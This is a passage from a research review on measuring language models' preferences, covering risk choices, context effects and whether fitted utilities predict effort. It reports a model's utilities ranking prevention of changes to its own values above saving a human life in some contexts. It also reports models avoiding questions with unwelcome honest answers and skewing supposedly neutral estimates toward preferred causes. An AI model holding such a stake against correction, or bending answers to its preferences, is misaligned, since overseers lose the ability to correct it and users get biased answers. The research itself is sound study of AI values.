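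*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) reports a similar division among 20 models tested on three pairs of lotteries. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a chooser who always takes the higher average payout. The choices of conversational models such as GPT-4.1 correlated at below 0.5 and depended heavily on which lottery came first. Comparisons between open models with and without training in mathematical reasoning suggest that this training accounts for most of the difference.

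The experiment varied the order of the lotteries, whether they involved gains or losses, and the kind of explanation the model had to give. It did not scale the probabilities, so it could not detect either certainty effect directly. Ge and colleagues also fitted prospect theory, and their main fit gave GPT-5.1 a probability-distortion parameter of 0.81, where 1 means no distortion. That figure is weak evidence, because three pairs of lotteries are too few to estimate the parameter precisely. For the 360 people who answered the same questions, the estimate was 0.79 in one version of the theory and 0.13 in another, although both versions fitted about equally well.

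Some studies report that models tend to choose sure amounts over gambles, which ordinary risk aversion explains without a certainty effect or any violation of independence. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), most models took the gamble in only 11% to 38% of questions where its average payout equalled the sure amount, though GPT-4o mini took it in 57%. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) likewise found risk-averse utility functions in models whose decisions were roughly rational, given the chances of success they reported.

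### Recalling famous problems

Kahneman and Tversky's questions appear in many textbooks, usually with people's answers. A language model may therefore choose the sure $3,000 because it has learned people's usual answer, and choose differently when the numbers are unfamiliar. Recall could also hide a certainty effect. Many of the same texts explain why the usual pair of answers is inconsistent, so a model that recognises the problem might give a consistent pair.

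The best evidence on this comes from a different problem, the St. Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if the first heads comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the average payout, so the average is infinite, but people will pay only a few dollars to play. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for the most they would pay. Most had their reasoning mode turned off. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of them gave a finite amount, and the median was $10.

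The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduces the average payout to $21, and 26 of the 28 models offered that amount. The shorter game is worse than the original because it removes the chance of the largest prizes and adds nothing. Since at least half the models had offered $10 or less for the full game, at least 12 offered more for the worse game. No utility function that increases with money can produce both answers, and neither can cautious expected utility or prospect theory.

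A natural explanation is that the models may have recalled the small bids found in texts about the famous game and calculated an answer for the unfamiliar version. But they could have behaved the same way without recalling people's bids. A model that normally bids the average payoff can't do so when the average is infinite, so it has to choose another number, and $10 is an obvious choice.

The low bids are hard to interpret as stable caution, because 13 of the 28 models offered nearly all of their money when the prompt gave them a fixed sum of either $100 or $10,000. Telling models to imagine that they were human moved 23 of 112 response patterns closer to people's and left 73 unchanged. Huang and colleagues did not scale any probabilities by a common factor, so their results concern recall and caution and can't show a certainty effect or its reverse.

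In tests that use choices between two lotteries, researchers usually guard against recall by altering the numbers. Ge and colleagues deliberately made their three pairs similar but not identical to classic ones. This makes recall less likely, but to measure its influence we would also need the same models' answers to the original questions. Itzhak and colleagues, by contrast, kept their prizes and probabilities close to the originals, so recall could explain their scores.

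Changing the probabilities moves the question to another part of the triangle, where people's choices change too, so it is safer to keep the probabilities and multiply both prizes by the same factor. Multiplying by 0.93 turns $3,000 and $4,000 into $2,790 and $3,720, amounts that few texts mention. So small a difference should hardly change a chooser's attitude to risk. If a model showed the certainty effect only with the original prizes, recall would be the likely reason. If it showed the effect with both sets of prizes, it might still have recognised the structure of the problem, so the experimenter should also change the setting, for instance from money to days of holiday.

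### Lotteries from the whole triangle

No published experiment appears to have given language models a test like Jain and Nielsen's, with lotteries spread evenly over the triangle. Buchanan and Foster described their portfolios only by average return and spread, so choices among them can't substitute for it. Two studies contain parts of such a test.

In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), Ellis and Huang asked people 13 questions about lotteries and had them describe their preferences in writing. Six of the questions were designed to reveal common ratio or common consequence effects. Ellis and Huang chose common ratio questions that should produce the standard effect for some prizes and probabilities and its reverse for others. Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted each person's answers to 13 similar questions. It was right 75% of the time when given the person's earlier choices and 71% when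 given the written description. The choices of the 76% of participants who showed at least one of the effects were harder to predict.

These questions could detect violations in both directions, but Claude was answering on behalf of particular people. Its accuracy measures how well it can infer their preferences and isn't clear evidence about its own. An expected-utility model fitted to each person's earlier choices was equally accurate, at 76%. Ellis and Huang's questions would test Claude's own preferences if someone asked it to choose for itself, with no person's choices or instructions in the prompt.

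Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, came closest to covering the triangle. They fixed the prizes at $0, $50 and $100 and had Gemma 2 9B make 3,000 choices between pairs of lotteries. After each choice, they kept the lottery the model chose and replaced the other with one drawn uniformly at random from the triangle. If the model's choices follow the Bradley-Terry rule, the lotteries it keeps will cluster in proportion to how strongly it favours them, which gives a map of its preferences.

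The map looked unlike the predictions of either expected utility or prospect theory. It also looked different from a second map, which Zhu and colleagues made by asking the model how much it would pay for each lottery. The model's choices and valuations disagreed, as people's do. However, the researchers compared the map with the theories by eye and did not count violations of independence. Each question paired a new lottery, drawn evenly from the whole triangle, with one the model had already chosen. A lottery drawn evenly from the triangle will almost never have a certain outcome.

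The choices could still support a rough test. With three fixed prizes, expected utility leaves only one number to estimate, the utility of $50 on a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for $100. A researcher could estimate it once from choices near the corner where $50 is certain and again from choices near the corner where winning nothing is certain. The two estimates should agree if Gemma's choices satisfy independence. A higher estimate near the $50 corner would suggest the certainty effect, and a lower one would suggest its reverse. The researcher would need to repeat some of the choices to allow for noise, and add questions with a sure $50 to test whether exact certainty matters.

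## Whether a model's utilities hold when the surrounding task changes

Most of the choices described so far came from bare questions that asked for a pick between two options. In everyday use, models make such choices while doing another task. Trhlik and colleagues put the same pairs of options inside a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script, and compared the resulting choices with answers to the bare question. They collected more than 1.2 million decisions from five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

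The prompt began with a line naming the writing task and included an instruction, after the options, to reason within that task. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing. Every question appeared in both orders. The options and comparison pool stayed the same, so neither could explain a difference between contexts. The patterns were similar when the model answered with a single letter and no written reasoning.

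### Countries and outcomes in five contexts

In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has cooler people, and two were more factual, asking which country is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy. For every model and question, Trhlik and colleagues tested all ten pairs of contexts for a difference, for a total of 300 comparisons. They found a significant difference in 37% of them, while chance alone would produce about 5%.

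They also changed the wording and the temperature for Llama 3.3 70B to see whether any change to the question would have had the same effect.

| What changed | Comparisons | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Writing task | 60 | 22 (37%) |
| Paraphrase of the question | 30 | 3 (10%) |
| Temperature | 150 | 8 (5%) |

These percentages show how often the researchers detected a difference, not its size. The controls also covered only one model and only the country questions. Still, random error would rarely move all five models in the same direction, as the writing task did. On the matters of taste, every model ranked Global South countries higher in the video script than in its average over the five contexts, and lower than that average in answer to the bare question, so the bare question was not a neutral midpoint.

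The other experiment used 50 outcomes, including a death averted in one of seven world regions, a gain or debt of $10,000, 100 elephants saved and a nuclear war. The average correlation between the rankings from any two contexts was 0.96. Yet an average of 60.8% of outcomes across the five models changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts, ranging from 44% for Llama 3.1 8B to 70% for Qwen3 and Claude. Each outcome was compared across ten pairs of contexts, and only 21.9% of the individual comparisons were significant.

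The ratios between utilities varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across contexts was on average 2.47 times the smallest, ranging from 1.69 times for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 times for Claude.

### Why the ranking can look stable when the ratios do not

The ranking of 50 outcomes can change considerably and still give a correlation of 0.96. The correlation would be 0.998 if every outcome swapped places with its neighbour, and about 0.96 if every outcome moved four places. As in the rewording checks described earlier, the correlation mostly reflects the large gaps between catastrophes and great benefits, which hardly depend on the writing task.

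Rankings changed most among outcomes of similar value. World events moved by an average of 1.4 places between contexts, human lives by 2.9 and animals by 3.1. When Claude was writing a school essay, its utilities ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions. The same was true for two regions when it was writing the video script and for none in the other contexts. Trhlik and colleagues count self-preservation among the least stable subjects, but the evidence for this is mixed. In three of the five models, the outcomes about the AI itself kept the same order among themselves in every context and moved only relative to other outcomes.

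Ratios can change even when no outcome changes rank. Suppose A has a utility of 1.2 in both contexts, while B has 0.4 in one and 0.8 in the other. A stays ahead of B, but the ratio falls from 3 to 1.5. A context that only made the model answer more consistently would not change the ratio, because it would multiply both utilities by the same factor. Errors in the estimates would change it, and the largest of five noisy ratios always exceeds the smallest. The figure of 2.47 should therefore be compared with the range from five repeats of a single context. Utilities near zero, discussed earlier, inflate the most extreme results but affect the median less.

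These ratios also differ from the exchange rates that Mazeika and colleagues calculated by finding the quantities at which two utility curves meet. Trhlik and colleagues compared lives with sums of $1 million and $100 million, found that the ratio varied 1.89-fold at the median, and concluded that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double. That follows only if twice as much money has twice the utility. Suppose instead that $1 million has a utility of 1 and every tenfold increase adds 0.25. If the utility of a life rises from 1.2 to 1.5, its ratio to the utility of $1 million rises by a quarter, but its price rises 16-fold, from about $6 million to $100 million. The monetary equivalent of a life could therefore vary by much more than 1.89-fold.

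### Different values, or a different guess about the writer

A model that chooses differently when writing a Reddit post may value the outcomes differently in that setting, or it may have the same values but choose what it predicts the person who asked for the post would want. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Some of the results fit the second explanation better. Claude's choices on the life expectancy question differed significantly in six of the ten pairs of contexts, and a change in values can't explain that, because the question has a correct answer. Claude also gave debts higher utilities in the Reddit context than elsewhere. It is hard to see why writing for Reddit would make debt more desirable, but a debt may make a better story. The video script requires the model to speak as the user who will deliver it, so the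 choice may not express the model's own preference.

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* gives some evidence that context can change a model's internal representation of its preferences as well as its final answer. Gemma 3 27B chose between tasks and carried out the one it chose. A probe trained on the model's activations as it read a single task predicted the utilities fitted to its choices with a correlation of 0.86. The experimenter then added instructions such as "You hate cheese". Utilities fitted under these instructions had a correlation of 0.11 with the original ones, but the same probe predicted the new utilities with a correlation of 0.63, so the activations it read had changed along with the model's choices.

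This doesn't settle the question, because a model playing a character may also represent what the character likes. The instructions stated a preference outright, whereas Trhlik and colleagues only named a writing task. The signal may also be a small part of what determines a choice. Adding it to the activations changed the probability of choosing a task by about 17 percentage points, and the experimenter tested this only on pairs of tasks that were already close.

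A better test would state in every context that the writer has no view about the options and wants to know the model's. If the differences came from guessing at the writer's wishes, they should then mostly disappear. The explanation matters little for predicting what a model will choose while it writes news articles, since the utilities have to be elicited in that context either way. It matters more for judging whether a model has a lasting goal that it would pursue in any task.

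### Who asks, and how

Developers have begun to run similar tests. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on how the company tested the model, Anthropic asked several models to choose between two situations. In one, Anthropic adopted a measure to improve the model's welfare that Mythos Preview had suggested. In the other, the model was slightly helpful, for example by saving a user several hours of work. The table shows how often two of the models chose the welfare measure.

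| Model | Plain question | Question from Anthropic's model welfare team | With a note that training may make models undervalue their welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

Mythos Preview chose the welfare measure 59% of the time when asked the plain question. It chose it more often when the question came from the welfare team, though the card gives the rate as 83% in one place and 91% in another. Random variation is unlikely to explain so large an increase, because Mythos Preview departed from its majority answer only 8% of the time when Anthropic repeated each choice 30 times with different wordings and orders.

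A model may infer from a mention of the welfare team which answer the questioner hopes for. The note about training is harder to classify, because it also gives the model a reason to reconsider. The models ranked in the same order in every version, so the test could support the claim that Opus 4.6 gives more weight to such measures than Sonnet 4.6 does, but not a claim about how much weight either gives them. The percentages may not apply to later models either, since Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 as somewhat more willing than its predecessors to put helping the user before its own circumstances.

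Another test in the Mythos Preview card counts against the idea that the model simply picks what it thinks the user wants. Anthropic presented pairs from a pool of 3,600 tasks and told the model it could choose which to complete. The model's preference ranking changed only moderately when the question was more casual, mentioned that other agents would do the remaining tasks, or asked which task was most enjoyable or engaging, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.89. But its ranking of the tasks by helpfulness correlated at only 0.48 with its preference ranking.

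Choices about money also depend on the setting. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025), in a Federal Reserve paper, found that most models divided a sum equally in games where one player decides the split, but moved towards maximising their own payoff when the prompt hid the social context. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models expressed more concern for other people and the environment when asked directly about their preferences than they showed in strategic games. A model's choices in one game still helped predict its choices in another, so utilities may carry over between similar tasks even when they don't carry over from a questionnaire.

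### A preferred outcome as a reward

In all these experiments, the model still had to pick an option. Zhou and Ackerman instead tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it had ranked highly. They asked seven models to write essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and named an outcome that a sponsor would fund if the model's entry won. In one version of each prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own fitted ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. The fitted rankings were a reasonable basis for the test because they had predicted held-out choices well.

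Three other models judged the resulting 8,400 pairs of texts without seeing the sponsor's promise. The researchers also tested whether the judges could detect a change in quality by running comparisons that changed something other than the model's preferred outcome. The table leaves out pairs without a winner.

| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the text written under the first condition | 95% interval |
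|---|---|---|
| High-utility or low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for maximum effort or no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The plea for effort produced a significant improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the preferred outcome produced none. The models could do better work and the judges could recognise it, so neither a ceiling on quality nor insensitive judging explains the result. Letting the models reason before writing an essay made no difference. The preferred outcome may still have a small effect, but the top of the interval is less than 4 points above chance, compared with 27 points for the plea.

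One objection is that nearly all the rewards were good. In three of the four sets of outcomes, the sponsor would save people or animals, and a conscientious writer might try equally hard to save one person or a thousand. But entries written for highly ranked outcomes were no better than those written for an ordinary sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman also compared them with entries written for no sponsor, and found that their quality did not rise with the outcome's utility.

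Harmful outcomes made the models' writing worse, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that the models did not believe in the competition. If they had not believed in it, they should have ignored those outcomes too. This result also complicates the conclusion that outcomes do not influence effort, since the models would presumably rank the harmful outcomes very low. Zhou and Ackerman chose these outcomes because developers had probably trained models to oppose them, so the worse writing may be a learned reaction to harmful requests.

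Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted utilities don't represent desires of the kind people and animals have, because a desire would motivate its owner to work for the outcome. They add that apparently misaligned preferences are therefore "not necessarily a safety concern". The first conclusion is well supported for these rewards and writing tasks. The second needs more evidence, because a preference can influence a model's choices without affecting the quality of its work. For example, a translator may work equally carefully for two charities but give all her own money to one of them.

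### Effort and choice

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute ranked 72 possible donation recipients by the preferences of five leading models. They then tested whether those rankings predicted the models' behaviour in separate conversations.

| What the model did | Relation to its earlier preferences |
|---|---|
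| Recommended one of two recipients | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Divided $100,000 among 36 recipients | Correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refused to recommend a recipient | More refusals for less-preferred recipients, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answered reading questions to win money for a recipient | Two models slightly more accurate for preferred recipients, one slightly less, two with no clear difference |
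| Completed longer tasks with tools | No difference found |

The correlations in the top row are the least surprising, because choosing where a user should donate is almost the same task as choosing which recipient one prefers. Dividing a sum is a stronger test of whether the ranking carries over to a new format. The results on accuracy and longer tasks broadly agree with Zhou and Ackerman's.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) did find a link between stated preferences and persistence. The researchers told models to send Bitcoin to a named recipient with a tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts before the model gave up. The number of attempts rose with how much the model had said it would like a donation to that recipient, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers call this work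 exploratory, and it covers fewer than twenty recipients. The finding can be reconciled with the null result on writing, because the model chooses between trying again and stopping after every error but doesn't choose the quality of an essay from two options.

Betley and colleagues also found preferences influencing answers that should not have depended on them. They asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a group of friends. GPT-5.5 picked activities more often the more it had said it liked them, with a correlation of 0.82, but this relation disappeared when it had a coin-flipping tool. In another test, a user asked how many spots all living giraffes have and mentioned that a donation would go to a good cause or a bad one depending on which side of a threshold the answer fell. Most models' estimates leaned towards the side that would help the good cause. In the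 giraffe test, the model could determine the outcome directly by naming a number, while in the essay competition a better essay would only have improved the chance of winning.

Choices between tasks are also fairly stable when the model has to do the work it chooses. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models, in separate conversations, had rated the tasks they consistently chose an average of 12 points higher than those they turned down. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks or questions and had them start on the one they picked. The models preferred short versions more strongly for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Preference cycles were rarer in the more capable models, as Mazeika and colleagues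 had found with hypothetical outcomes.

In these experiments the models chose which task to do, whereas Zhou and Ackerman's rewards were distant events such as lives saved in another country. A model could have steady preferences about what to do next but no preferences that make it work harder for a distant result. An experimenter could test whether the utilities of distant outcomes influence a model's decisions by keeping the writing task the same and letting the model choose which sponsor's competition to enter.
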